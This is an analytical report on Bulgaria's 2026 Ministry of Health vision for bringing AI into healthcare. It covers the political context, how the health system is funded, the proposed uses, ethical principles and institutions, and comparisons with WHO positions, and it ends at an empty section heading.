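# Bulgaria's 2026 vision for artificial intelligence in healthcare

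## The health system and the political moment behind the document

In February 2026 Bulgaria's Ministry of Health published a 16-page policy document on bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the country's healthcare by 2030, titled *Визия за внедряване на изкуствен интелект в здравеопазването* ("Vision for the implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare", the vision for short). The vision covers uses ranging from reading scans and managing hospital beds to dispatching ambulances, with doctors making the final decision. The ministry announced it on a Monday, probably 16 February, three days before Silvi Kirilov, the minister behind the project, handed over his office.

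BTA, the national news agency, reports in *Health Ministry Develops Vision for Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that the Health Ministry put the text on its website and sent it to the Ministry of Electronic Governance for coordination. The latter leads Bulgaria's work on the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems based on their risk, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Still Lacks Oversight of High-Risk AI Systems*. The vision looks unfinished because the file name contains the word "Draft" and the chapter numbers jump from X to XIII.

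### A minister on his way out

Kirilov is a urologist who had run three hospitals, according to his official Bulgarian government biography, *Silvi Kirilov*. He belonged to the cabinet of Prime Minister Rosen Zhelyazkov, which resigned on 11 December 2025 after weeks of street protests over corruption and tax rises, Lefkowitz (2026) reported for Reuters in *Bulgaria's caretaker government takes over, pledges to secure conditions for fair elections*. The vision appeared two months later, while the outgoing cabinet was still in office. A caretaker cabinet took over on 19 February 2026. In Bulgaria, the president appoints such a cabinet to run the country until parliament can elect a regular government. President Iliana Iotova chose Andrey Gyurov, a deputy governor of the central bank, to lead it and set a parliamentary election for 19 April, the eighth in five years.

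So Kirilov was an outgoing minister. Under Article 111 of the constitution, a Council of Ministers (the cabinet) that has resigned continues to perform its functions until a new one replaces it. Constitutional Court judge Orlin Kolev reads this as applying whether the successor is a regular or a caretaker cabinet, according to BNR, the national radio. In April 2021 parliament barred another outgoing government from issuing new debt, awarding concessions and selling public hospitals, among other things. BTA's *Constitutional Court Finds Moratorium against Borissov Government Illegitimate* reports that the court later ruled parliament had no right to do so. Kirilov was therefore entitled to publish a policy document in his last week.

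It would be hard to bind the next minister to the vision. The constitution gives the conduct of domestic policy to the Council of Ministers in office, a principle the Constitutional Court applied again in 2026 when it found that parliament had overstepped its authority. Caretaker ministers guarded that freedom closely. When parliament voted to make them table for ratification an international charter that the previous government had already signed, they asked the Constitutional Court whether the vote was constitutional (The Sofia Globe, *Bulgaria’s caretaker government refers Parliament’s vote on ‘Board of Peace’*). The vision, published on a ministry's website, has far less weight than that signed charter.

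Bulgaria can give health policy lasting authority through its National Health Strategy, which the minister proposes, the Council of Ministers approves and the National Assembly adopts, according to OECD's *Overview of Bulgaria’s health system*. The vision had only reached the stage of one ministry writing to another. The Bulgarian Ministry of Health largely acknowledges this in the closing chapter, where it makes the whole scheme depend on political consensus, an agreed roadmap, secured funding, a communication plan and a council to carry it out. The minister had three days left in office and could supply none of these. His successor could drop the vision without repealing anything, but EU law on AI and health data would still apply.

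That successor was Mihail Okoliyski, a psychologist by training who had headed the World Health Organization's Sofia office from 2014 to 2023, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria's Gyurov caretaker Cabinet*. At the handover he named prevention, early diagnosis and better communication of health risks as his priorities, according to BTA's *Caretaker Ministers Assume Posts* (2026). The first two overlap with the vision, but neither requires AI. The Ministry of Electronic Governance also got a new minister that day, Georgi Sharkov. His doctorate in artificial intelligence might have helped the vision, but his stated priority was the coming election and its voting machines.

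### Who runs and pays for Bulgarian healthcare

Bulgaria has compulsory social health insurance. Employees and employers together pay 8% of income, the tax agency collects the money, and the state pays the contributions of children, students, pensioners and some of the unemployed. The money goes to a single public insurer, the National Health Insurance Fund (NHIF), which buys care from hospitals, practices and pharmacies at prices and volumes it negotiates with the medical, dental and pharmaceutical unions. The state funds emergency care and inpatient psychiatric care directly from its budget.

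The Ministry of Health plans strategy and supervises the system through 28 regional inspectorates. Policy is highly centralised, as the OECD says of the system's governance, but hospitals and practices govern themselves. The state owns the university hospitals, psychiatric hospitals and emergency centres, and shares responsibility for the district hospitals with the municipalities. Private providers deliver most care outside hospitals. General practitioners (GPs) are largely self-employed, and their income comes mainly from a fixed NHIF payment per registered patient plus fees for particular services such as screening and vaccination. A minister can publish a vision for all of these people but employs few of them, and many would have to choose and install the software themselves.

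Hospitals earn most of their NHIF money through "clinical pathways", standard courses of treatment with set conditions for payment. According to the OECD's *The resilience and sustainability of Bulgaria’s healthcare system*, the pathways require a stay of at least two days for reimbursed procedures. As a result, inpatient care accounts for 94% of hospital spending in Bulgaria, against an OECD average of 62%. The ministry hopes AI will reduce admissions, but under these rules a hospital that avoids an admission also loses the payment for it.

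The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed Bulgaria's health system as part of the country's application to join. The figures below come from the two chapters just named and are for 2023 or the nearest year.

| | Bulgaria | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 75.8 | 81.1 |
| Deaths that prevention could avert, per 100,000 people | 228 | 145 |
| Deaths that timely treatment could avert, per 100,000 people | 161 | 77 |
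| Doctors per 1,000 people | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Nurses per 1,000 people | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Generalists as a share of all doctors | 13% | 21% |
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 8.6 | 4.2 |

Bulgaria has plenty of doctors and a very large number of hospital beds, but too few nurses and GPs. The nursing shortage is unlikely to end soon, because the country trains 7.6 new nurses a year per 100,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 45.7. Heart disease, stroke and other cardiovascular diseases cause 62% of deaths. Stroke kills 244 people per 100,000, a higher rate than in any OECD country and well above the OECD average of 54.

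### The problems the ministry hopes AI will ease

The ministry writes that prevention and early diagnosis are underdeveloped and that most effort goes into treating disease at a late stage. It says that doctors and nurses have too much paperwork, that staff are ageing and too few young people are replacing them, and that data are fragmentary and badly connected. It also lists regional inequality, recurring shortages of medicines, extra payments by patients and the closure of municipal hospitals.

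Most of this agrees with what outsiders have found. The OECD's *Assessment and recommendations* identifies the main problems as too much reliance on hospitals, too little prevention, a shortage of health workers that is worst in rural areas, and health data that administrative procedures make hard to use. The ministry goes further, writing that AI, along with other technologies, could considerably improve all these problems and in some cases help to solve them completely. It adds that experience abroad clearly shows a return on investment in all clinical and administrative processes, and names eight countries, including Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom, but cites no study for any of them. This is a very strong claim to make about all processes, and software could do much more about some of the listed problems than others.

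Estimates quoted by the OECD attribute 36% of Bulgarian deaths in 2021 to behaviour and environment, and 29% of people smoke daily, about twice the OECD average. A program can identify the patients most likely to have a heart attack, but a GP usually then has to see them, persuade them to stop smoking and prescribe tablets, and Bulgaria has too few GPs. AI looks more promising for deaths that timely treatment could avert than for prevention, because a faster or more accurate diagnosis might change the outcome directly.

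Paperwork is probably the problem AI suits best, since some systems now write medical documents competently. But a good part of the gain needs no AI, because getting rid of a form saves more time than having a machine fill it in. In September 2025, Kirilov and his colleagues replaced children's paper health cards with electronic ones, and he told doctors that such steps were meant to reduce their administrative burden, according to the website of the national health information system (his.bg, 2025).

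The staffing problem is harder. The OECD names emigration, ageing and uneven distribution as key challenges for the whole workforce, and low pay and poor working conditions keep people out of nursing. Software that takes over documentation would give nurses useful time back, but it would not raise their pay or do physical work such as turning a patient in bed. AI could help solve the problem of scattered data, but that problem also limits AI, because somebody must put patient records in order before a system can learn from them.

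### What clinical AI is

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and helps to detect, diagnose, predict or treat illness. To train a program, developers give it a large set of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, often millions or more, until its outputs fit the examples well. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so a particular output can be hard to explain. Expert systems, an older kind of medical software, follow explicit "if this, then that" rules that people write, for instance from a treatment guideline. The ministry also counts these systems as AI, although they do not learn.

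*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Bayram, Leventi and colleagues, 2026), a review in a Bulgarian medical journal, sorts the field by technique into machine learning, deep learning, language processing and computer vision. Sorting it by what the systems produce is more useful to a patient or a doctor.

Developers train image-analysis programs on medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans or tissue slides, that specialists have already labelled. The programs then mark suspicious areas on new images or move urgent scans to the front of the queue. The radiologist can look at the same image and disagree, which makes this the easiest kind of clinical AI to check on the spot, at least in principle.

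Risk prediction uses facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and earlier illnesses, to estimate the probability of a medical event. The estimate can cover years, as with heart disease or diabetes, or hours, as with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor cannot check this probability by examining the patient more closely. If a program gives each of 1,000 people a 10% risk of a stroke within ten years and about 100 of them have one, the program was right, even though no one could have known beforehand which 100 it would be. Someone also has to decide how high the risk must be before the program raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more of the people who will fall ill but also gives staff more false alarms to deal with.

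Text-generating models learn from huge amounts of writing to continue a text one small piece at a time. With the right instructions, they can turn notes or a recorded conversation into a patient history or a discharge summary. The ministry uses the common term "hallucination" for their typical error, a false statement written as confidently as the true ones. An invented allergy reads just like a real one, so the doctor has to check the text against the record or what the patient told her.

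The ministry also describes AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of tasks such as searching for information, summarising it and filling in a document. They can assist a person at each step or run the whole process on "autopilot". The ministry writes that human oversight is possible in both modes, though on autopilot a person may see only the finished document.

The ministry presents surgical robots in several university hospitals, platforms for remote consultations and online appointment booking as AI already in use in Bulgaria, but these are not necessarily AI. A surgeon at a console typically controls a surgical robot's movements, a remote consultation can be an ordinary video call, and a booking system needs little more than a calendar. Any of them may include a component that learns from data, but none needs one to work, so they are weak evidence that Bulgarian hospitals have much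 experience with clinical AI.

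## What the document proposes

The Bulgarian Ministry of Health acknowledges that the country's hospitals have not got far with AI. It describes the current situation as fragmented, without central coordination, common standards or a shared idea of how the separate systems should fit together, and it wants the vision to provide that idea. But much of the text consists of lists, with some entries only two or three words long, and it reads more like an inventory of what AI might do in medicine than a plan for introducing it in a particular hospital.

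### The case for acting

The ministry gives three reasons for bringing AI into Bulgarian care. Other countries already use it in areas from diagnosis to drug development, and Bulgaria risks falling behind in technology and organisation if it doesn't. National policy also has to match EU rules, namely the AI Act, the European Health Data Space (EHDS, a regulation on access to health data and their reuse) and the Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable for harm from defective products, including software. Finally, the ministry argues that Bulgaria needs AI to draw up a complete strategy for the sector's digital transformation, to make care more efficient and transparent, and to coordinate its use of present and future technology.

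Falling behind other countries in medical AI matters to patients only if the systems work, and the ministry largely assumes they do. The EU rules justify having a policy on medical AI, but not buying more of it.

The argument about a digital strategy is the strangest, because one would expect a ministry to write the strategy before deciding where AI fits in. The ministry had already written one, the *Национална стратегия за електронно здравеопазване и дигитализация на здравната система 2030 г* (2023), a national strategy for e-health and for digitalising the health system. It was on the ministry's website by September 2023 and, like the vision, runs to 2030, but the vision does not mention it.

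The ministry was also helping to prepare another strategy, for the digital transformation of the whole country from 2026 to 2030, according to its activity report for 2025 (Ministry of Health, 2026). The report's e-health chapter lists 18 pieces of work, such as real-time checks on prescriptions and a register of infectious diseases, but does not mention AI in any of them. The vision therefore probably did not come from the ministry's everyday digital work, although a report on 2025 would not necessarily cover a document published in 2026.

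The ministry does not want automated decisions to replace doctors' skill, and it rejects uncontrolled systems that are biased or produce made-up answers. It also rules out "uncontrolled and purely commercial use" of unverified platforms and health data, and calls this an insurmountable principle.

The ministry's most distinctive concern is that students and young doctors might become mentally confined to whatever a particular platform offers them. It returns several times to the fear that AI could displace mental effort, lasting memory and critical thinking, in patients as well as doctors. Part of this concern is deskilling, in which professionals lose an ability after relying on a tool, but students may never acquire the ability at all. For example, a trainee radiologist who always sees the program's marks before looking at the scan might never learn to find a small tumour without them.

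### Six ethical principles

The Bulgarian Ministry of Health starts from UNESCO's 2005 Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights and adds six principles of its own.

The vision applies the medical rule "first, do no harm" by requiring a clinical assessment, a pilot and clear evidence of benefit before a system goes into wide use. The expected benefit must also exceed the risk, and there must be a way to detect harm early. For a program that looks for strokes on CT scans, evidence of benefit ought to mean evidence that patients do better, not just that the program is accurate. The ministry does not define "clear evidence" or say who would judge it.

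Human control means that health professionals keep the final decision and the professional responsibility. The ministry wants everyone's role set out in advance as "who–what–when". For a sepsis alarm, for example, a hospital might specify which nurse receives it, which doctor the nurse calls and how quickly. The ministry also warns of algorithms that covertly steer people's behaviour or the system's resources.

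Explainability requires that both professionals and patients can understand a system's decisions, with extra tools and procedures for opaque systems. Fairness requires regular audits for errors and bias, and training data that represent the population. The ministry wants to avoid excluding people disadvantaged by region, age, social status or illness. For example, a program trained only on data from patients at the big Sofia hospitals might work less well for elderly people in a mountain village.

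To protect patients' data and dignity, the ministry wants access to patient data to be limited and the data to be anonymous or pseudonymised (with a code replacing the patient's name). It also wants patients to be told when AI is used in their care, and staff to respect their preferences. The ministry does not say whether patients could refuse the AI and still get the same treatment.

The sixth principle describes a procedure for handling ethical conflicts. The ministry wants a new council to discuss disputed cases, and a clear way for staff and patients to report problems and get a response. Few people would object to any of the six principles. The do-no-harm rule would have the most practical effect, because applying it strictly would require the ministry to delay some of its own proposed uses until there is evidence to support them.

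### Ten fields of use

Chapter IV lists the main uses of AI in medicine, and the ministry says the list is not exhaustive. The table gives one example from each field.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis and image interpretation | Finding abnormalities on scans and moving urgent ones forward |
| Prediction and prevention | Estimating a person's risk of heart disease, diabetes or cancer |
| Robotic surgery and assistance | Guiding the surgeon during an operation |
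| Hospitals and resources | Planning beds, operating theatres and schedules |
| Personalised medicine and wearable devices | Analysing breath, sweat, urine or blood to predict disease |
| Emergency care | Ranking calls by urgency and by the location of ambulance crews |
| Public health | Finding gaps in vaccination |
| Mental health | Directing people to digital therapy where there are no specialists |
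| Disability | Smart prostheses |
| Neurotechnology | No use named, only ethical conditions |

The ministry allows AI for anything on the list only if students, teachers, medical staff and administrators all have the necessary AI literacy, which includes knowing that a system can produce convincing but false content and reproduce prejudices about sex, ethnicity and culture. Read literally, this means one untrained clerk could prevent a hospital from using software that reads scans. The ministry probably means something weaker, such as requiring training for the people who use a given system.

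Most of the entries are fragments, and some combine uses that carry different risks. In radiology, the ministry lists detection, prioritisation and segmentation (tracing the outline of a tumour or an organ) together. A detection error can lead a doctor to overlook a tumour, while a prioritisation error can leave a patient waiting with a brain haemorrhage that the radiologist would have recognised at once.

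For emergency care, the document proposes software that would process incoming calls faster than dispatchers can, rank them by urgency and take account of where crews are, so that dispatchers can position the crews better.

For mental health, the ministry proposes directing people in areas without specialists to digital cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment in which patients learn to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. This fits less easily with its promise that AI will not replace professionals. In most of the other fields a professional works alongside the software, but here the software is used because no specialist is available. It may still be better than no treatment, but the ministry does not say who would supervise the therapy.

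Neurotechnology covers devices that measure, change or stimulate the activity of the brain and nerves. For these devices, the ministry follows UNESCO's position and the international debate on "neurorights", and asks for especially strong protection of dignity, personal autonomy and mental integrity.

In a footnote near the end, the ministry takes back much of what it proposes on personalised medicine. It describes using AI in genomics, the study of a person's whole set of genes, and using genes to choose drugs and doses as merely indicative. It would allow both only with strict law and a clear and broad public consensus at global and European level. It is hard to see how anyone could establish a global consensus on this. Yet chapter IV still lists genetic risk scores and the choice of drug doses without any such warning.

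The ministry makes dental care one of the vision's eleven aims and mentions planning for braces, implants and root-canal treatment. But it doesn't list dentistry among the ten fields or among the eleven health areas in chapter X, which regroups the uses.

Chapter X adds that hospitals would get early alarms for sepsis and acute kidney failure, and that cancer doctors would get help spotting relapses. The ministry also includes "prior authorisations" under clinical pathways and drug lists, without explanation. The term usually means that an insurer decides before a treatment whether to pay for it. If the ministry means this, a doctor's final say over the diagnosis would not help the patient much once a program had refused payment. The ministry should have said who would decide on payment.

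### Four kinds of platform

In chapter 5.2, the Bulgarian Ministry of Health divides AI platforms into four kinds by purpose and risk. Clinical platforms, such as a sepsis alarm, serve diagnosis, treatment, emergencies and monitoring. They work with the most sensitive data, and the ministry wants the strictest validation and traceability for them. Administrative platforms, such as a program that schedules operating theatres, handle schedules, beds, supplies, finances and documents. The ministry would require checks and data security for these too.

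Research platforms reuse health data for science, policy or innovation, for example to study which heart patients return to hospital within a month. They would mostly use pseudonymised or anonymous data. Patient apps, such as a phone app that tracks heart rhythm through a watch, would need informed consent and strict access control. The ministry is concerned that people may use such apps instead of seeing a doctor, which could lead to late diagnosis, wrong self-treatment and missed danger signs.

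Products classified as clinical face the heaviest requirements, but some products will fit more than one category, and the ministry provides no rule for classifying them. For example, a program that predicts which patients can go home tomorrow helps a manager plan beds, and it can also influence a doctor's decision about whether to discharge someone. Its supplier would have an interest in calling it administrative to avoid the heavier requirements.

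The document limits the use of one technique, reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a series of decisions and adjusts itself according to the feedback. The ministry considers it suitable for personal treatment regimes such as drug dosing, but only in an environment that doctors strictly control. This caution is sensible because a program that learned dosing by trial and error on patients would harm some of them.

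The ministry describes the AI available at the end of 2025. It expects this description to become outdated quickly, and writes that it will have to update the vision and the strategic documents that follow.

### The bodies the ministry wants to create

The Bulgarian Ministry of Health recommends a national platform for validating and testing AI in healthcare. Hospitals and suppliers would use it to check software against common standards, and could also use it as a starting point for the regulatory procedures required for medical AI. A good argument for this is that a program that works well abroad may do worse in Bulgaria, where hospitals have different scanners, doctors write their notes in Bulgarian and the patients are different. The ministry writes that every solution will be tested under local conditions, but it does not say who would run the platform, whether suppliers would have to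 use it, or whether a hospital could still buy a product that had failed. The team and organisation using a system would remain responsible for its use and results.

Shared test environments would be real clinical settings in which companies, universities and hospitals try out new systems. The ministry, the Bulgarian Drug Agency and ethics committees would supervise them. The test environments seem to be for products still in development and the validation platform for finished ones, but the ministry does not explain how the two would relate.

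The ethics council would include members from ethics, law, clinical practice and patient organisations. It would develop methods for assessing risky scenarios and examine complaints and incidents. It could recommend changes in practice or the withdrawal of a system. If a program repeatedly missed strokes in women, for instance, the council could advise hospitals to stop using it, but the ministry does not say that the council could order them to. In chapter IX the ministry assigns ethical oversight to a "national board", and never says whether this is the same body.

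A National Fund for Medical AI would pay for pilots, validation and the building of working systems, and favour projects with a clear clinical benefit and a measurable effect. The ministry hopes to make funding more predictable by combining the state budget, public-private partnerships and three EU programmes: EU4Health, Digital Europe and Horizon Europe.

The vision proposes an implementation council to carry out a future roadmap for bringing AI into healthcare. Its members would come from a lead ministry or agency, supporting ones, academia, civil society and other interested parties, but the vision does not name the lead body. It also proposes a yearly public report on the progress of AI projects, the money invested and the results on key indicators, which it does not specify. Such a report could be very useful because it would let outsiders see which pilots had failed, provided someone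 chose the indicators before the pilots began.

### From one pilot to the whole country

New systems would start as pilot projects, then be tested in one or several regions, and expand to the whole country if the results were positive. A sepsis alarm, for example, might start in a single hospital, then spread to hospitals in two or three regions, and then to the rest of the country. At each step, the Bulgarian Ministry of Health wants an analysis of effects, costs and risks before anyone invests in the next one.

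Piloting a system before national use is reasonable, and much better than buying it for every hospital at once. But the decision to expand depends on a positive result, which the ministry does not define, and it does not ask for a comparison group. Suppose deaths from sepsis fall in the pilot hospital during the year after the alarm is introduced. The alarm may have saved lives, but the hospital may also have hired more nurses or admitted patients who were less ill that year. Without similar wards that don't use the alarm, nobody could tell whether it caused the fall, and a weak product could reach national use.

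The ministry recommends judging the projects by financial gains, such as fewer and shorter hospital stays and fewer duplicate tests. It also recommends considering quality of life, staff productivity, equal access and health results, but does not say which criteria should come first when they conflict. For example, a program that finds more early cancers may be good for patients but raise costs for years.

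The vision also calls for regular technical and clinical audits after a system is introduced, and staff would switch off any system that had become risky. The ministry wants digital and "analogue" fallbacks, which presumably include paper and telephone, as well as exercises and tests on borderline cases. These short entries are among the more practical in the vision, because a hospital that has used a program to manage its beds for two years may no longer have staff who remember how to do it by hand.

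University projects would focus on the heaviest burdens on the health system. The ministry recommends teams that combine medicine, computing, mathematics, ethics and law. It wants to require clinical validation and a plan for real use, not just publications. It promises researchers and developers controlled access to anonymous health data in a protected environment, from which they could not copy the raw data. It attaches a demanding consent rule to this sharing.

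### Training for students, staff and the public

The Bulgarian Ministry of Health describes training in more detail than almost anything else. Medical and dental students would take compulsory and elective modules on "AI literacy in medicine". They would learn how models work and where they fail, what kinds of systems exist, and which laws govern data. Teachers would also discuss real cases in which AI had helped or hindered a decision, so that students learn to think critically about AI instead of depending on it. A separate ethics module, accompanied by a handbook of scenarios, would cover bias, conflicts of interest such as industry funding, and the division of responsibility between person and system.

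Practising doctors, dentists, pharmacists, nurses and others would get accredited courses in working with AI tools. The ministry lists virtual and augmented reality simulators for surgical skills, simulations of emergencies, and structured practical exams in which software records a person's actions, mistakes and reaction time.

Most of these examples use technology to teach medicine, not to teach people to question the technology. A surgeon can become very good on a simulator and still accept a wrong suggestion from a diagnostic program. The case discussions planned for students come closer to what the ministry says it wants, and practising staff need them at least as much, since they would be the ones using the systems before 2030. A simple exercise would be to show doctors scans with the program's findings, some deliberately wrong, and count how many errors they catch.

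The ministry promises information programmes for patients, parents and guardians on the safe use of health apps and devices. The programmes would explain what consent to data use means, how to recognise a dubious service and when to see a doctor instead of relying on online advice.

The ministry's training chapter also covers how to handle errors. Standard protocols would set out who tells a patient about an incident involving AI, when and how. They would cover how to explain the roles played by the algorithm and by human judgement, how someone accepts responsibility, and how the problem will be corrected. Hospital managers and press officers would get training as well, to prevent both cover-ups and panic. This is one of the better ideas in the vision, and a single hospital could adopt it without waiting for a national fund or council.

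None of the training plans includes a number of hours, a number of trainees or a starting year.

### Promises, recommendations and gaps

The Bulgarian Ministry of Health writes that some proposed measures "will" happen, but calls others only "advisable" (*целесъобразно*) or says it recommends them.

| Proposal | Wording |
|---|---|
| Training for students and staff | Will |
| Information programmes for the public | Will |
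| Protocols for errors involving AI | Will |
| Testing of every system under Bulgarian conditions | Will |
| Shared test environments | Will |
| National validation and testing platform | Recommended |
| Ethics council | Advisable |
| National Fund for Medical AI | Advisable |
| Yearly public report | Advisable |
| Implementation council | A condition for carrying out the vision |

The ministry mostly promises courses, campaigns and protocols, and is more cautious about new institutions. Some of its promises therefore depend on measures it hasn't promised. It says every AI system will be tested locally, but only recommends the national platform that would set the testing standards. It also promises shared test environments, but only suggests considering how to encourage the partnerships that would work in them.

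All of these promises also depend on the five conditions in the closing chapter: public and political consensus, a roadmap, funding, a communication plan and the implementation council. The ministry writes that the vision "could" go ahead if these are in place.

The ministry could write a communication plan and at least draft a roadmap on its own, but consensus and funding depend heavily on others. The document does not say which condition should come first, although a government would find it hard to secure funding before it had a roadmap showing what the money was for.

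The document recommends three first steps. One is a communication plan, with messages about what the technology does and does not do, and preparation for a crisis. Another is a set of measures against unequal access: targeted funding for regional and municipal hospitals, remote consultations, shared national platforms and monitoring of the digital gap between districts. The last is public acceptance, which the ministry hopes to win by involving patients, professional bodies and non-governmental organisations in discussions and pilots. The first steps do not include writing the roadmap, choosing a first pilot or estimating the cost, any of which would have done more to get the vision started.

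The vision gives no cost or funding figures. It sets no deadline before 2030, which is itself a general horizon not tied to any specific task. It also has no numerical targets, such as a shorter wait for scan results or a share of hospitals with a working system. The ministry rarely says who would do what, though supervision of the test environments is one of the few exceptions. The introduction sets a goal of defining models for phased introduction in every area, but the document describes only a general progression from pilot to regional to national use. Without measurable targets, nobody could compare the results in 2030 with the plan.

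The text also looks like a draft. Besides the jump from chapter X to XIII, the section numbering skips from 5.4 to 5.6, and a heading between 1.1 and 1.3 has no number. It has no date and doesn't name an author or approving official.

### The press statement

According to BTA, the ministry said the vision guarantees that AI will be a tool to assist specialists, with final medical decisions made "solely by physicians". But the vision itself presents this as an ethical principle, and the ministry proposes no penalty for a hospital that ignores it.

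The vision also differs from the press statement on who keeps the final decision. In the vision, the Bulgarian Ministry of Health gives it to "health professionals", a wider group than physicians. This is closer to how care works, since a pharmacist may have to judge a program's warning about two drugs, and a nurse may be the first to decide whether an alarm is real. The promise in the press statement was therefore stricter and probably less realistic.

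BTA's report of the statement omits the five conditions and says the project "envisages" phased introduction. People who read only the news would have thought the ministry had a programme ready to begin, when it had not yet written the roadmap.

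## How others would bring AI into Bulgarian care

A member of the European Parliament, the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO), a Bulgarian software company and several Bulgarian doctors have also described how they would use AI in medicine. They were speaking generally, not answering the ministry, so the disagreements below come from comparing their statements rather than from a debate.

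### Small hospitals first

Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament who sits on its public health committee, spoke at the AI Expo Bulgaria forum in November 2026. According to the newspaper Duma (23 November 2026), he asked how AI could help doctors find illness early and treat more patients, instead of remaining a privilege of a few big hospitals and the richest health systems. The article ends with contact details for his parliamentary group, so the group probably wrote it.

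His example is a small municipal hospital that uses software to analyse medical images. The software would assist the doctors there and make it easier to consult specialists at a university hospital. Patients might then get a diagnosis sooner and avoid unnecessary journeys.

There is a good argument for starting in hospitals far from specialists. A university hospital already has radiologists who would notice most of what a program detects. Where the nearest radiologist is two hours away, a program that flags a probable brain haemorrhage could change the patient's care that night. But these remote hospitals also have the fewest people who could tell when the program is wrong. Vigenin's link to university specialists partly solves this, although a hospital can send a scan to a distant specialist without any AI. A fair pilot would therefore compare the program plus the specialist with the specialist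 alone.

Vigenin wants the state to set aside part of each yearly increase in health funding for early diagnosis, prevention and new technology. He says EU money can help but cannot replace the state's responsibility. He expects this spending to lower costs in the long run, but Duma reports no figures for that. He also points out that Bulgarian patients pay a larger share of health spending out of pocket than patients anywhere else in the EU. If hospitals charged extra for an AI reading, the poorest patients could miss out even where the software was available.

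The ministry also wants to support municipal hospitals, but Vigenin is firmer about paying for it from the national budget.

He would judge the technology by whether patients are diagnosed faster, doctors work more efficiently and people in smaller places have better access to treatment. These are sensible measures, but a faster diagnosis can still be wrong, so someone would have to count errors too.

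President Iliana Iotova, who opened the forum, stressed a different goal, that Bulgaria should help develop new technologies and not only use them. The two goals could compete for money, because developers would probably want to work with the big hospitals that have the most data, while Vigenin wants small hospitals to benefit.

### Rules and training first

Hans Kluge, WHO's regional director for Europe, thinks countries are introducing AI faster than they are learning to govern it. In *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* (Kluge, 2026), a statement he gave in Lisbon on 15 July 2026, he said that every country using AI in health needs a strategy, liability standards and training for the staff who use it. He was speaking at a press conference with the Portuguese and Brazilian health ministers and did not mention Bulgaria.

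His figures come from a survey that WHO ran between June 2024 and March 2025. In *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region*, Adib, Letchford and colleagues (2026) explain that each country named a coordinator, who gathered national experts to answer 60 questions. WHO staff asked the coordinators to clarify unclear answers. Fifty of the region's 53 countries replied. The table combines the paper's results with Kluge's.

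| What countries reported | Number or share of the 50 |
|---|---|
| AI in use for diagnostics | Nearly two-thirds |
| An AI strategy specifically for health | 4 |
| A general AI strategy covering several sectors | 33 |
| An agency that monitors AI use in healthcare | 12 |
| Ethical guidelines on AI, for health or for all sectors | 14 |
| A policy on how affected people can complain about AI | 5 |
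| Liability standards for AI, or guidance on applying existing ones | 4 |
| AI education for health professionals before they qualify | 1 in 5 |
| AI training for health professionals already working | 1 in 4 |

Bulgaria took part in the survey, since only Bosnia and Herzegovina, Monaco and Turkmenistan did not reply. Adib and colleagues give results for groups of countries, and Bulgaria is in an eastern European group of ten that includes Poland, Romania and Russia. Eight of the ten have a general AI strategy. Bulgaria is very likely among them, because it adopted one in 2020, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. Bulgaria's answers about liability and training can't be determined from the group results. The country answered the survey almost a year before the ministry published the vision.

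The 27 EU countries use AI somewhat more than the region as a whole. In the same survey, 74% of them reported using it in diagnostics and 63% reported using chatbots for patients, according to *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, a news item from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC).

These figures need some caution because governments were describing themselves and, as Adib and colleagues acknowledge, could interpret the terms differently. A country with one pilot in one hospital might report using AI in diagnostics. Kluge says that only 1 in 12 countries has a strategy to govern AI in healthcare responsibly. That is harsher than the survey supports, because two-thirds have a general strategy that may cover health. A separate health strategy can fit medicine better and move faster, as Adib and colleagues point out, but it may also clash with the rules for other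 sectors.

Counting strategies also doesn't measure their quality. If Bulgaria adopted the vision as it stands, WHO could add the country to the survey's short list of those with a health AI strategy, but Bulgaria wouldn't be much better prepared. Adib and colleagues recommend goals with deadlines, solid monitoring, and oversight by established agencies instead of temporary bodies, and the vision falls well short of that.

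Kluge asked for governance to keep pace with deployment, but WHO does not ask countries to slow down. He said that the technology is working and gave the example of Coimbra in Portugal, where image analysis helps clinicians identify chest diseases and fractures faster, though he gave no numbers for the effect. Investor.bg (16 July 2026), a Bulgarian business site, reported the Lisbon event under the headline that Europe must speed up the introduction of AI in hospitals, but Kluge did not call for that in his statement. The headline of Euronews' *Europe needs to catch up with the AI surge in hospitals* (2026) is closer to what he meant.

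WHO wants more adoption and expects better rules to help bring it about. UN News (2025) reported that 43 countries in the survey named legal uncertainty as a leading barrier to AI, and 39 named cost. Nearly all the countries surveyed considered clear liability rules for manufacturers, hospitals and users an important way to increase uptake. David Novillo Ortiz, who advises on AI at WHO/Europe, said that without clear legal standards, clinicians may be reluctant to rely on the tools and patients may have no clear way to seek redress. For example, a radiologist might refuse to use a program if she did not know whether a court would blame her for ignoring its warning.

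This is plausible, but it rests on what officials expect, not on a comparison of countries before and after they clarified their rules. Clear rules can also discourage use. If the law clearly required the radiologist to pay for every error the program makes, she would have a strong reason to switch it off. So the content of the rule matters at least as much as its clarity.

Delay also harms patients if a tool would help them, and not everyone in Brussels shares WHO's priorities. On the day in November 2025 that WHO published its regional findings, the European Commission proposed loosening some AI rules to reduce bureaucracy, according to Health Policy Watch's *European Commission moves to ease AI rules*.

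WHO/Europe later went further and argued that progress on AI in health should be measured by readiness to govern it rather than the speed of deployment. It based this conclusion on a five-week online discussion with participants from 105 countries, according to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*. Readiness is a poor measure on its own, because a country could have a strategy, an agency and a liability law without AI having helped a single patient.

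### Software that meets the patient first

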